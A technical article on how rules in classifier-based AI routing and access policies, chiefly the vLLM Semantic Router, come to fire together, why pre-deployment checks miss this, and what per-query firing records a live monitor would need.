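# Monitoring live traffic for conflicts between classifier-based policy rules

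## Classifier-based policies and how their rules come into conflict

A classifier-based policy is a set of rules for how a computer system handles each request, whose conditions depend on scores from machine-learning models. Operators of AI services use such policies to choose which language model answers a question, refuse attempts at misuse, remove personal data from messages and decide who may read which documents. Older policies rely on facts that can be checked directly, such as an address in a firewall rule or a listed word in a word filter. Hatefulness can't be checked this way, so a hate-speech filter blocks a message when a model's score for hatefulness is high enough. In *From Alignment to Access Control*, a survey of how AI applications enforce policy, Baracaldo (2026) calls this soft enforcement because the mechanism is statistical and comes with no guarantee. Baracaldo also observes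 that business applications have to satisfy several overlapping policies at once, while existing tools handle one policy at a time.

Two rules that an author wrote for different cases can both apply to the same request. The system then carries out only one of them or both, and the author may have wanted neither outcome. How often this happens depends on what users send, which the author doesn't know when writing the rules. A monitor on live traffic would count these cases as they occur.

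### How a policy reaches a decision

The vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that picks a language model for each incoming query, is a convenient example because its developers have published both its design and a study of its conflicts. It is also in real use. vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) reports more than 150 contributors and 300,000 downloads of the project's models within a year of launch. The router only classifies, and in the set-up that agentgateway (2026) describes, a separate gateway sends it the prompt, receives a routing decision and acts on it.

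The router first runs each query through a set of detectors called signals, each of which gives the query a score, usually between 0 and 1. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, sort these signals into three families. Crisp signals check something definite, such as a keyword, the length of the prompt or the user's group, and return 0 or 1. Geometric signals turn the query into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measure its cosine similarity to the embeddings of reference phrases. Classifier signals come from neural networks trained on labelled examples to recognise categories such as the subject of a query, personal data, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules.

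Each signal fires when its score reaches a set threshold, and only this yes-or-no result is kept. A rule has a condition, which joins one or more signals with AND, OR and NOT, as well as an action and a priority. The rule fires when its condition holds. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the project's white paper, includes a sample rule that fires when the keyword signal for urgency fires and the mathematics signal does not. If several rules fire, the one with the highest priority applies. If none fires, the query goes to a default model. According to the white paper, there are 50 or fewer rules in practice, and 50 rules make 1,225 pairs that might fire together.

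Priority is the default way of choosing between firing rules, but the white paper also defines a confidence strategy, which averages the scores of the satisfied conditions within each firing rule and picks the rule with the highest average. This recovers some of the information that the thresholds discard. However, keyword signals and other yes-or-no detectors count as 1.0, so a rule based on a single keyword outranks one based on a cosine similarity of 0.9. The white paper favors priority for production systems, where operators want the router to be predictable.

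According to vLLM's *Signal-Decision Driven Architecture*, the earliest version of the router sorted each query into one of 14 subject categories and chose a model on that basis. Conflicts between subjects were therefore hardly possible. The developers abandoned this design because real queries have several aspects. A request for urgent help with a security hole in authentication code was classified only as computer science, so the router ignored its urgency and security risk. The developers fixed this by letting several signals fire at once. Co-firing, meaning that two signals or rules fire on the same query, is therefore intended. It becomes a conflict when the two rules call for different actions and either one action is lost or both are wrongly applied.

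### The quantum-tunnelling query

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-rule policy. The mathematics signal covers college mathematics and abstract algebra, and its rule, with priority 200, sends queries to a mathematics model. The science signal covers college physics and college chemistry, and its rule, with priority 100, sends queries to a science model. Both signals have a threshold of 0.5. A user asks, "What is the quantum tunneling probability through a potential barrier?" Mathematics scores 0.52 and science 0.89, so both signals and both rules fire. The mathematics rule wins because it has higher priority, although its score barely cleared the threshold and the science score was much higher. The router gives no warning because it has applied the policy as written.

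The scores for mathematics and science, 0.52 and 0.89, add up to 1.41, so the example only works if something scores the two subjects independently. Many classifiers end in a softmax, a function that converts raw outputs into shares of a total of 1. With a single softmax over subjects, a science score of 0.89 would leave at most 0.11 for mathematics, and the mathematics signal could not fire. Independent scoring is possible in this router because vLLM describes its subject signals as multi-label, so one query may belong to several subjects. Later in their paper, Liu and colleagues reuse 0.52 and 0.89 as cosine similarities, which don't have to add up to 1 either. They pass these two values and a third, 0.31, through a sharp softmax to show that only science survives. They report results of 0.24 for mathematics and 0.72 for science, but the correct figures are about 0.02 and 0.97, which support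 their point more strongly.

For any pair of rules, it therefore matters whether the scores come from one softmax or two separate detectors. A softmax limits how severe the overlap can be but does not prevent it, since with thresholds of 0.4, a query that scores 0.45 and 0.48 fires both signals. The same choice exists in newer tools. gen-ai.news' *What is Decision 3.0?* (2026) reports on a family of models from the router's developers that answer multiple-choice, yes/no and scoring questions about a text. Such a model picks one subject when asked to choose from a list, but it can answer yes to both mathematics and science when asked about each separately.

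### Six types of conflict

Liu and colleagues distinguish six types of conflict, three of which require only crisp conditions. In a *logical contradiction*, a rule's condition can never hold, as with "mathematics and not mathematics", so the rule never fires. In *structural shadowing*, one condition implies another. For example, if a high-priority rule covers all staff and a low-priority rule covers staff with urgent requests, the low-priority rule never receives a query. In *structural redundancy*, two conditions are equivalent, so the lower-priority rule is again useless. Software can find all three by logic alone, before any user sends a query.

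The remaining types arise from scores. A *probable conflict* exists when two signals both fire on a non-trivial fraction of real inputs. In Liu and colleagues' example, one signal recognises researchers by their behaviour, another recognises medical professionals, and both might fire on questions about biostatistics. *Soft shadowing* means that the higher-priority rule wins although the losing rule's signal has a much higher score, as on the tunnelling query. A *calibration conflict* occurs when two signals both fire near the boundary between categories that the author declared disjoint. The tunnelling query is also an example of this, because a physics question sets off both signals even though their subject lists have no entry in common.

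A single pair of rules can show all of these last types of conflict, but an observer needs different information to detect each one. A probable conflict requires the co-firing rate, which is the share of live queries on which both rules fire. Soft shadowing requires both rules' scores and which rule won. A calibration conflict requires knowing which categories the rules' author meant to keep apart. Liu and colleagues give no numbers for any of this, including how large a fraction is non-trivial or how far apart two scores must be before priority counts as having overruled the evidence. Anyone who builds a monitor has to choose those values.

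### What a conflict costs

In routing, a conflict usually sends a query to the wrong model. The tunnelling query goes to a mathematics model, which may be weaker on physics or may do perfectly well. Errors like this lower average quality or raise costs, and co-firing is only one source of them. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), a comparison of commercial routers, found that choosing at random between two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Opus 5, gave more accurate answers at the same cost than every router except the vLLM one, which had the advantage of being fitted to the study's own training data. No router showed more than a weak association between a query's difficulty and the chosen model's ability. If routers choose that poorly in general, the few queries misrouted by priority are probably not an operator's main worry.

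Rule conflicts are more serious in access control. Liu and colleagues describe a system that infers a user's role from the content of requests. One rule opens a library of restricted papers to verified employees whose queries meet a 0.8 threshold for similarity to a researcher's. If someone later adds a signal for medical professionals and both signals fire, a user may get permissions that the policy's author meant for another group, which is a privilege escalation. How this happens depends on how the system combines rules. If the first matching rule wins, the user gets one role's permissions, possibly the wrong role's. If the system grants everything that any firing rule allows, the user gets both roles' permissions.

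An API gateway checks requests before passing them to a company's services. When more than one rule fires on the same request, the gateway may drop a control, which leaves a security gap, or apply one twice, which restricts too much. Liu and colleagues see the same hazard in data pipelines that sort records by sensitivity.

The Semantic Router is also exposed to the first of these failures, because each of its rules has its own safety measures. The white paper mentions a coding rule that leaves out checks for personal data and a customer-support rule that enforces them strictly. If a customer pastes an error log full of names and e-mail addresses into a support request, both rules could fire. If the coding rule has the higher priority, the checks never run, so a conflict that seems to affect only the choice of model also removes a privacy control.

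All of these cases are constructed. Liu and colleagues report no co-firing rate for real traffic, and it is not known how common such losses are.

### Thresholds, calibration and shifting traffic

The threshold determines a classifier's *operating point*, which consists of its true-positive rate (the share of queries in the class on which the signal fires) and its false-positive rate (the share of queries outside the class on which it fires). Liu and colleagues, in the white paper, suggest a jailbreak threshold of 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool, where false alarms are the greater nuisance. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) shows how much the threshold can matter in its test of a monitor that spots AI agents heading for failure. At a threshold of 0.957, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 11.3% of failures. At 0.750, it caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms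 were correct. Lowering a threshold can only add firings, so for two rules that rest on one signal each, it can raise the co-firing rate but never reduce it.

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the queries it scores at 0.8 belong to the class. Cosine similarities are not probabilities, so a similarity of 0.75 does not mean a 75% chance that the query belongs to the class.

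Two classifiers can be jointly wrong even when each passes its own calibration test. Suppose that every query is either mathematics or science, never both, and that half of the queries scoring 0.52 for mathematics also score 0.89 for science. If 11% of that half and 93% of the other half are really mathematics, then 52% of the whole group is mathematics, which matches the score. The science score can also be correct, with 89% of the first half being science. But on that half, where the two rules conflict, the mathematics score is almost five times too high, and checking either classifier alone would not reveal the error. If a question about tunnelling instead counts as both mathematics and science, then 0.52 and 0.89 may both be correct, and the mistake is the policy author's declaration that the categories are disjoint.

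A classifier is calibrated only relative to a particular population of queries. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the queries a classifier was tuned on and the queries it now receives. If x is a query and y is its correct label, there are three kinds of shift, depending on which probability involving x and y changes.

In an input shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same: users ask about new things, but each question would still get the same label. *SeLMRoute* (2026), a paper on another router, creates such a shift deliberately. It uses familiar data to set a threshold for rejecting uncertain queries, then applies that threshold unchanged to a subject area new to the router. One lesson was that the router can characterise a query confidently while having little evidence about how the candidate models perform on such queries.

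In a shift of class proportions, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. There are more physics questions than before, say, but they look like the old ones. The operating point does not move, because both of its rates refer to one class at a time. What a firing is worth does move. A physics detector that catches 85% of physics queries and fires on 5% of the others is right 94% of the time if half the traffic is physics, and only 47% of the time if a twentieth is. Co-firing moves too. If the mathematics and science signals co-fire on 30% of physics queries and 1% of the rest, growth in the share of physics from 5% to 15% takes the co-firing rate from about 2.5% to 5.4%, with no change in either classifier. (These percentages are invented, but the arithmetic is general.)

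The third kind is a change in P(y|x), the relation between a query and its correct label. For example, an operator might buy a better mathematics model and decide that physics calculations should now go to it. The correct label for those queries changes, but the scores and the co-firing rate stay the same, so counting firings can't reveal the change. Conversely, if the operator replaces the model behind a signal, scores and co-firing may jump even though the traffic is the same.

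### Where the idea of a live monitor comes from

The proposal to monitor production traffic for these conflicts comes from two sentences on future work in Liu and colleagues' March 2026 paper. They point out that their checks on the written policy miss calibration conflicts, because these depend on how the classifier behaves on real queries. They suggest that a monitor could estimate the probability of co-firing from production traffic to catch conflicts that emerge after deployment, including those caused by distribution shift. They offer no algorithm or alarm rule and ran no experiment on the idea.

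As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a working monitor for co-firing, in which two rules with different actions fire on the same query, or a measurement of how often it happens on live traffic. Some later work is closely related. The router's v0.3 release, which vLLM (2026) announced in June 2026, added conflict detection to the policy language and can make a declared family of signals yield a single winner. It also keeps traces of how queries reached their routes, which a monitor could use. Two other papers cover the monitoring of deployed safety classifiers. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) combines an alarm for shifted traffic with a second "canary" classifier, whose disagreement with the first may point to an attack. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses a classifier's internal state to estimate the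 probability that a verdict departs from the operator's policy, then tracks those estimates without labels. Both papers concern errors in a single safety decision rather than conflicts between rules.

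## What checks before deployment can and cannot show

Network engineers met an earlier version of this problem in firewalls. A firewall is an ordered list of rules that allow or block packets by address and port, and the first rule that matches a packet applies. Liu and colleagues build on the work of Ehab Al-Shaer and Hazem Hamed, who in 2004 classified the ways two firewall rules can interfere. One is partial overlap. For example, if one rule blocks everything from a certain range of addresses and another allows everything sent to port 443, packets from that range to port 443 match both rules. Software can detect this just by comparing ranges, because addresses and ports are whole numbers within fixed limits.

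The software can also describe the overlap exactly, so an engineer can decide which rule should get those packets. It can't predict how many will arrive, but the engineer can fix the list without knowing that. Rules based on machine-learning scores are harder to repair this way, because nobody can tell from two classifiers and their thresholds which questions trigger both. The operator then needs to know how often the overlap occurs, which the written policy doesn't show.

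### Three kinds of condition

Liu and colleagues state a theorem that ranks conflicts by how hard they are to detect before deployment. If all conditions are crisp, a logic solver can find the conflicts. If the conditions are embedding similarities, finding conflicts becomes a geometry problem. If they are classifier scores, then according to the theorem, detecting calibration conflicts is undecidable without knowledge of the queries the classifier will receive.

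A logic solver treats each signal as a variable that is either true or false, and searches for a combination of values that satisfies both rules' conditions. Solvers can also handle limits on prompt length, expressed as inequalities between whole numbers. For example, one rule might cover urgent queries that are not mathematics, and another might cover mathematics. Both could fire only if the mathematics signal fired and didn't fire on the same query, so the solver proves that they never co-fire. The proof holds however inaccurate the mathematics classifier is, because it relies only on the fact that a signal either fires or doesn't. Logic can therefore determine whether some pairs of classifier-based rules can co-fire, which the theorem's ranking obscures.

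Suppose one rule applies to prompts that contain the word "urgent" and another to prompts of more than 32,000 tokens. The solver finds that both can fire on the same prompt, and anyone could write such a prompt. But we can't tell from the policy whether one query in ten matches both rules or one in a million.

This example shows that whether any query could fire both rules is a separate question from how often real queries do, but the theorem conflates the two. Liu and colleagues assert that, for embedding signals, the *probability* of co-firing can be computed from the model alone, but their proof sketch only shows how to test whether two regions overlap. Computing a probability requires knowing how queries are distributed, for embeddings as well as for classifiers and keywords.

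The word "undecidable" is also misleading. In computer science it usually means that no program can answer a question correctly in every case, and the proof sketch doesn't establish that. The policy and the model don't determine how often the rules fire together, because that also depends on the traffic. In the invented example from earlier, the rules fire together on 30% of physics queries and 1% of other queries. With the same rules, classifiers and thresholds, the co-firing rate would be close to 30% on a site for physics students and close to 1% on a cooking site. More computing power wouldn't help without information about the traffic.

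A single example, such as the tunnelling query, is enough to prove that two classifiers can fire together. Proving that they can't is usually infeasible in practice, because it would mean ruling out every possible prompt. It is easy in one case. If both scores come from the same softmax and both thresholds are above 0.5, the scores can't both exceed their thresholds, because they add up to at most 1. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same project, describes jailbreak and personal-data classifiers as opaque functions that an operator can only test empirically.

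### Overlapping caps

The geometric test applies to embedding similarity, which Liu and colleagues consider the most common case in practice. An embedding model places every text at a point on the surface of a sphere with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their points, measured from the centre of the sphere. A signal that requires a similarity of at least 0.75 to a reference text fires on every query within 41.4 degrees of that text. This region is a spherical cap, like the area around the North Pole down to some latitude.

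An example from vLLM has a technical-support signal with a threshold of 0.75 and an account-management signal with a threshold of 0.72, which corresponds to 43.9 degrees. A point can lie in both caps only if their centres are no more than 41.4 + 43.9 degrees apart, or about 85 degrees. In terms of similarity, for thresholds a and b, the caps overlap when the centres' cosine similarity is at least

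ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

For 0.75 and 0.72 this comes to 0.54 − 0.46, or about 0.08.

That is a very low bar, since a similarity of 0 means that two texts point in perpendicular directions. Chen and colleagues recorded a similarity of 0.11 between a request to create a ticket in Jira, a task-tracking program, and a signal for sending Slack messages, which they treat as a clear non-match. Yet two signals whose reference texts were only that similar would already have overlapping caps at vLLM's thresholds.

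Lower thresholds make the test even less informative. Chen and colleagues first set the threshold for their embedding signals to 0.78, at which two caps overlap if their centres' similarity is at least 0.22. The real embedding model gave lower similarities than they had planned for, so they reduced the threshold to 0.70, and to 0.65 for messages between agents and tools. At 0.70 the caps overlap unless the similarity is below −0.02, and at 0.65 unless it is below −0.16. At thresholds this low, the test would flag nearly every pair of signals, including unrelated ones.

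A result of "no overlap" proves that the two signals can't co-fire as long as the embedding model stays the same. A result of "overlap" shows only that there is a point on the sphere where both signals would fire, and perhaps no text has an embedding there.

The size of the overlap also doesn't show how often queries fall into it. One of the models that Chen and colleagues used has 384 dimensions, and on a sphere in that many dimensions, a cap with a radius of 41.4 degrees covers less than one part in 10⁶⁰ of the surface. If queries were spread evenly over the sphere, no signal would ever fire. Real queries cluster in tiny parts of it, and only the traffic shows which parts. An operator could still sort the warnings by how similar the reference texts are, since closer pairs probably fire together more often. Liu and colleagues don't report how well similarity would predict the actual rate.

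The test they describe also assumes that each signal has a single centre. But in the white paper, Liu and colleagues define an embedding signal's score as the input's highest similarity to any of several reference texts, so the signal fires when the input falls within the cap around any of those texts. A correct test has to compare each of one signal's reference texts with each of the other's. Two signals with ten texts each require 100 comparisons, and the signals overlap if the caps of any pair do. Averaging each signal's texts into one centre can miss such an overlap.

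Other routers shape these regions differently. The networking company NetFoundry lets operators compare a query with the centre of a route's examples, the closest example, or all examples on average, and warns that using the closest example is more prone to false positives. At the same threshold, that setting accepts queries from a larger region than the other two. If a route has two examples 60 degrees apart and a threshold of 0.75, scoring by the closest example gives two caps with a radius of 41.4 degrees, while scoring by the centre gives one cap of that size, halfway between the examples. Scoring by the average gives a single cap with a radius of 30 degrees, because no query can be very close to both examples. An operator who changes this setting therefore changes the possible overlaps, even if the thresholds stay the same.

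Measuring the angles is also difficult in practice, because the software that checks the policy has to run the embedding model. Chen and colleagues point out that most deployment pipelines don't run models while building a configuration. They suggest computing the distances beforehand but say that no workflow for this exists yet. The router's current documentation, vLLM Semantic Router's *Partitions*, describes a narrower check that can warn when the centres of signals in a declared exclusive group are too similar to separate cleanly.

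### Checks on the written policy

The router's policy language has a validator that checks policies before they take effect. According to the white paper, it looks for broken syntax, references to signals that don't exist, and impossible values such as a similarity threshold above 1. It can also suggest corrections for typos, such as "math" for "mth". None of these checks concerns overlap, so Liu and colleagues added more.

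The *category-overlap check* applies to subject signals. A policy author defines each signal by listing categories from MMLU, a collection of exam questions sorted by subject, and the validator warns if two signals list the same category. This catches mistakes such as listing college physics under both mathematics and science. But the check compares only category names and does not test how the classifier behaves, so the policy in the tunnelling example passes because its two lists have no categories in common.

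The *guard warning* appears when two rules use the same type of signal and neither excludes the other. The validator then suggests an exclusion. For the tunnelling policy, it would change the science rule's condition from "science" to "science and not mathematics". The query would still go to the mathematics rule, because mathematics still scores 0.52 and fires. With two rules like these and selection by priority, the suggested guard can never change where a query goes, because the mathematics rule is already selected whenever mathematics fires, and the guard has no effect when it doesn't.

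With the guard, the two rules no longer fire together, but the two signals still do. A monitor's count of co-firing rules would therefore fall to zero, even though the same physics questions still went to the mathematics model. If the router selects by confidence instead, the guard is harmful because it stops the science rule from firing, even though science would have won with 0.89 against 0.52. Putting the guard on the mathematics rule would send the tunnelling query to the science model, along with every real mathematics question that sets off the science signal.

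The warning is also badly targeted. It depends on the type of signal, not the subject, so a law rule and a cookery rule trigger it just as a mathematics rule and a physics rule do. Ten unguarded subject rules produce 45 warnings, one for each pair. But a subject signal and an embedding signal that both respond to physics questions produce no warning, because their types differ.

A more thorough approach replaces the list of rules with a *decision tree*, as Mohamed Gouda and Alex Liu proposed for firewalls in 2007. In Liu and colleagues' version, the tree first tests for a jailbreak, then for mathematics and science together, then for each subject alone, and ends with a default. Each query follows exactly one path. The joint branch sends the tunnelling query to a physics model, a sensible choice that the original policy couldn't express.

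The compile errors that Liu and colleagues describe don't force the author to deal with the overlap before the policy ships, although they say the tree does. The compiler rejects a tree that has no default or contains an unreachable branch. An author who leaves out the joint branch and writes "if mathematics, else if science, else default" passes both checks but has rebuilt the priority list. A compiler could require a branch for every combination of signals, but 14 subjects have 16,384 combinations. Even with a joint branch, the author has to choose one destination for every query that sets off both signals, without knowing what those queries are or how many will come.

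Liu and colleagues also propose a stricter language in which a policy author can join two rules with an operator that means "exactly one of these", and the compiler rejects the pair unless it can prove the rules disjoint. Their example shows how hard this is to apply. It marks the pairing of mathematics and science as an error but accepts the pairing of a jailbreak rule and a personal-data rule, even though a jailbreak attempt containing somebody's phone number would trigger both. A compiler that required proof would have to reject nearly every pair of independent classifiers.

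### Test queries

Since the written policy can't settle the matter, the next step is to try some queries. In the router's language, an author can write a TEST block, which lists queries and the rule that should handle each one. Liu and colleagues' example has four, including the tunnelling query, which is supposed to reach the science rule. They give two accounts of how the validator uses the block. In one, it runs the queries through the live signals and reports any that go to the wrong place. In their description of the implementation, it only checks that the named rules exist and that the queries are not empty, which wouldn't detect any conflict. Chen and colleagues describe tests that do run the queries, and they call this validation of known cases, not a proof about all cases.

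Such tests proved useful to them. They had set thresholds using stand-ins for the real models, and several tests failed when they switched to the real ones: similarities were between 0.70 and 0.75 instead of above 0.85, and the personal-data detector flagged place names. Every test passed after they adjusted the thresholds and the list of permitted data types. But lowering thresholds until the expected rules fire also lets those rules fire on other queries, and tests of the expected cases may not reveal that.

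A test that checks only each query's destination can miss co-firing even on the queries it includes. If a question about the integral of sin(x) matches both mathematics and science, priority sends it to the mathematics model, and the test passes. Tests could easily record more. API7, which makes another gateway, has a test tool that shows every route's similarity score for a prompt and whether that score reached the threshold, so an operator can see when a second route also qualified.

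The choice of queries is a bigger problem. Red Hat (2026) wanted to improve how the Semantic Router sorts queries into four levels of difficulty but had no labelled queries from production. Its engineers wrote 48 examples by hand and used language models to expand them into 1,157. Filtering left 1,009, which they split into 805 for training and 204 for testing. Training raised accuracy on the test set from 80.4% to 98.5%, reducing errors from 40 to 3. All three remaining errors were between the medium and complex levels.

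This is a large improvement, but it was measured on queries derived from the same 48 seeds as the training data. The engineers also deliberately included borderline cases, and on the hardest of these, the models that checked the labels disagreed about half the time. Such a test set is useful for finding problems but doesn't reliably measure how common they are, because its share of borderline queries depends on how the engineers built it rather than on what users send.

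*Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents IBM software that generates adversarial prompts from a written policy to test an application before release. These tests also won't necessarily cover cases where that policy overlaps with another. The paper mentions conflict detection only as something that a shared policy format would make possible.

Suppose an operator tests 3,000 queries drawn at random from those that users will send, and two particular rules never fire on the same query. If the true co-firing rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The test therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence. It doesn't rule out a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 conflicts a day on a service with a million daily queries.

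If a test finds no conflicts in n queries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For 204 queries, that limit is 1.5%, or about 15,000 conflicts a day at the same volume. For four queries, it is more than half of all queries. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, the operator would need 300,000 representative queries, and at that point it may be easier to measure the live traffic. The limit also applies only to traffic like the sample. If a school starts using the service and sends physics homework, the earlier test doesn't show how often those queries cause conflicts.

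### Removing co-firing with softmax

Instead of looking for overlaps, an operator can make them impossible. Liu and colleagues propose that the author declare a group of signals mutually exclusive, after which the router passes their similarity scores through a softmax. For signals with scores s₁ to sₖ and a positive number T, called the temperature, the new score of signal i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(sₖ/T)).

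The new scores add up to 1, and a low temperature exaggerates the differences between them. Liu and colleagues call this *Voronoi normalisation*, after the Voronoi diagram, which divides a space into regions that each contain the points nearest to one centre. It requires no retraining, because it changes only how the router uses the scores.

This formula gives the corrected scores for the tunnelling query. Dividing the three similarities by a temperature of 0.1 gives 5.2 for mathematics, 8.9 for science and 3.1 for the third signal. Their exponentials are about 181, 7,332 and 22, so science gets 97% of the total and is the only signal above a threshold of 0.5. The figures Liu and colleagues printed don't fit any single temperature.

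Liu and colleagues claim that at most one signal in a group of k can score above 1/k, because the scores add up to 1. This is true for two signals but false for three or more. For example, with similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.30 and a temperature of 0.1, the scores are 0.54, 0.44 and 0.03. The first two are above one third, so both signals fire.

Lowering the temperature makes it rarer for both signals to fire but doesn't rule it out. At 0.01, the same query gives 0.88 and 0.12, and only one signal fires. But a query whose two best similarities differ by 0.002 gives about 0.55 and 0.45 at that temperature, and both fire. The theorem holds for every query without an exact tie, but only in the limit as the temperature approaches zero, and a router has to run at a nonzero temperature.

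The correct threshold is one half. Two scores can't both exceed 1/2 if they add up to no more than 1, and this holds for groups of any size at any temperature. In groups of three or more, no lower threshold is safe, since the top two scores can be nearly tied just under 1/2. Chen and colleagues repeat the 1/k claim, but their compiler generates code that uses 0.5, so the code has the right guarantee.

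Their code also requires the original similarity to exceed its own threshold. This matters because softmax discards the overall level of the scores. A query that has little to do with any signal in a group might have similarities of 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02. At a temperature of 0.1, the first signal would get a score of 0.72 and fire. Requiring the original similarity to exceed 0.70 prevents this.

The router's documentation describes a simpler version than the theory does. Each signal first fires by reaching its own threshold. If several members of a group have fired, the router keeps the one with the highest confidence. Softmax rescales the confidences without changing which one is highest, so the guarantee follows from keeping only one signal and does not depend on 1/k. If no member has fired, the router adds a default member as though it had fired.

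This prevents signals in the same group from firing together, but each group can contain only subject signals or only embedding signals. vLLM Semantic Router's *Projections* describes a maintained configuration with one group for subjects and another for the user's intention. A query can have a winner in each group, so a rule based on subject can still conflict with one based on intention.

Normalising scores within a group does not remove the difficult queries. The message "I can't log in since I installed the update" may trigger both technical support and account management. After normalisation only one remains, perhaps because it scored 0.78 and the other 0.77, and a slightly different wording could reverse the result. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between two very similar centres runs through an area full of real queries. Normalisation removes the co-firing that would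 have revealed this ambiguity, leaving only a small margin between the two best scores as a sign of it.

With a threshold of one half, a conflict can also send a query to the default route. Similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.57 become 0.39, 0.32 and 0.29 at a temperature of 0.1, so no signal fires and the query takes the route set for unrecognised queries. The documented version never sends a query that has set off a signal to this route, but it does assign a default group member when no signal in the group fires. In vLLM's example, the support group defaults to technical support, so a customer who asks about neither of the group's subjects is recorded as a technical-support case, and the final result alone doesn't show that the technical-support signal never fired.

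## Recording which rules fire on each live query

To measure co-firing, an operator has to know every rule that fired on a query, including the rules that didn't decide where it was sent. A log of outcomes alone can't distinguish the tunnelling query from an ordinary question about integrals, because in both cases it shows only that the mathematics rule sent the query to the mathematics model.

### The firing record

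A firing record holds each rule's score on one query and whether the rule fired. The fields below, together with a list of the categories that the author declared disjoint, are enough to detect all three types of conflict that arise from scores. The version numbers, time and session key are invented.

| Field | Tunnelling query | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Score of every signal | Mathematics 0.52, science 0.89, and all others | Shows how confident each detector was |
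| Thresholds | 0.5 for both | Shows why each signal fired |
| Rules that fired | Mathematics, science | Gives the co-firing count |
| Winning rule | Mathematics | Shows which action the router carried out |
| Policy and model versions | Policy 12, classifier 3 | Keeps incomparable scores apart |
| Time | 5 March, 14:02 | Lets the operator follow changes |
| Session key | 7f3a | Links queries from one conversation |
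| Chance of selection | 1 | Corrects for sampling |

The raw scores are the most useful part of the record because they let the operator replay old traffic under new thresholds. If the mathematics threshold had been 0.6, for example, only the science rule would have fired on the tunnelling query. Repeating this comparison over a month of records gives the co-firing rate for any threshold the operator is considering, without changing the live router. The record has to include scores below the current threshold so that the operator can test lower ones. It should also include the scores from before any softmax, because adding a signal to an exclusive group changes every normalised score in it.

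Replay assumes that users would have sent the same queries anyway. This assumption is safe for the first message in a conversation but less safe for later ones, because a different model might have answered differently and prompted a different follow-up.

These records are small. Fifty scores of four bytes each take up 200 bytes, so a million queries a day would add about 200 megabytes of scores.

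### Why single-rule counts are not enough

Liu and colleagues' white paper lists the measurements that the Semantic Router reports, including how often each type of signal matches, how often each rule matches, and how the rules' confidence is distributed. Liu and colleagues suggest using these to find thresholds that need adjusting and rules that match too broadly. vLLM Semantic Router's *Metrics & Monitoring* documents counters for subject classifications, tokens per model, and how often the router changed the requested model. All of these measurements describe one signal, rule or model at a time.

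Separate counts for each rule put only loose limits on how often two rules fire together. If one rule fires on a share a of queries and another on a share b, their co-firing rate is between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). For rules that fire on 10% and 8% of queries, the range is 0% to 8%. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.8%, but that estimate is correct only if the rules fire independently, and rules for neighbouring subjects probably don't.

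With 50 rules, an operator could keep a counter for each of the 1,225 possible pairs. The counters would give current co-firing rates using few resources, but they can't be used to recompute those rates under other thresholds, and they don't show whether 20 co-firings came from 20 users or one.

### What the router stores about each query

The router can also produce a trace of each request, which is a timed log of the steps in handling it. According to the white paper, a trace contains the result of each type of signal and the rule that matched. An operator could apply every rule's condition to those results to work out which other rules would have fired. The older guide, vLLM Semantic Router's *Distributed Tracing with OpenTelemetry*, lists only a single subject, whether the detectors found personal data or a jailbreak, and the reason for the route. It recommends tracing 10% of requests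 in production.

Router Replay, a debugging tool introduced in January 2026 (vLLM, 2026), comes closer to a firing record. It saves the matched signals, the winning rule, the chosen model and the time. The example record has signal names but no scores, so a monitor could use such records to count co-firing at the current thresholds but not to replay queries at others. To count co-firing, the monitor would have to match two sets of names, because the example's rule refers to signals called "math_keywords" and "math", whereas the record lists "calculate", "equation" and "mathematics". The listed fields also don't cover jailbreaks or personal data.

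That version kept a separate store for each winning rule, and each store held the latest 200 records by default. A rule that won 100 queries a minute would have two minutes of history, while a rule that won 200 a week would have a week. Pooling the stores would give far too much weight to rare rules. In the current documentation, vLLM Semantic Router's *API and Observability*, the default store is a PostgreSQL database, which is better suited to long histories.

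Version 0.3 added some of the missing scores. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Projection traces and replay*, the record now shows the raw score of each contender in an exclusive group, the winner, and the margin between the top two. It also shows when the router assigned a group's default member, so a message that set off no support signal no longer looks like a real technical-support case. But this detail covers only signals that the author already declared exclusive, so the record doesn't make the same comparison between a subject signal and an intention signal in different groups.

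The router's confidence figure can't replace the missing scores, because yes-or-no classifiers count as 1.0 however narrowly they passed. Suppose a rule with a classifier score of 0.66 wins over one with a score of 0.98. Both rules have a confidence of 1.0, so the soft shadowing looks like a tie. Averaging over a rule's conditions can also hide soft shadowing. If the mathematics rule in the tunnelling example also required an urgent keyword, and the query contained one, the rule's confidence would be (1.0 + 0.52)/2 = 0.76, and the gap to science would shrink from 0.37 to 0.13.

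Version numbers are another weak point. vLLM lists "Which config version produced this behavior?" among the basic questions that operators must be able to answer. But vLLM Semantic Router's *feat* (2026), a feature request from July, reports that some replay records lacked a reliable model and configuration version. Without this information, an operator might apply today's rules to last month's signals and find conflicts that never happened. For multi-model systems, vLLM proposes a run record that links each decision to the exact policy and components behind it.

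### Queries and rules that leave no record

The records may not be representative. According to vLLM Semantic Router's *Router Replay*, a route can switch off replay for itself. If the mathematics route did so, every conflict between mathematics and science would be missing from the data, because mathematics has priority and those queries all take its route.

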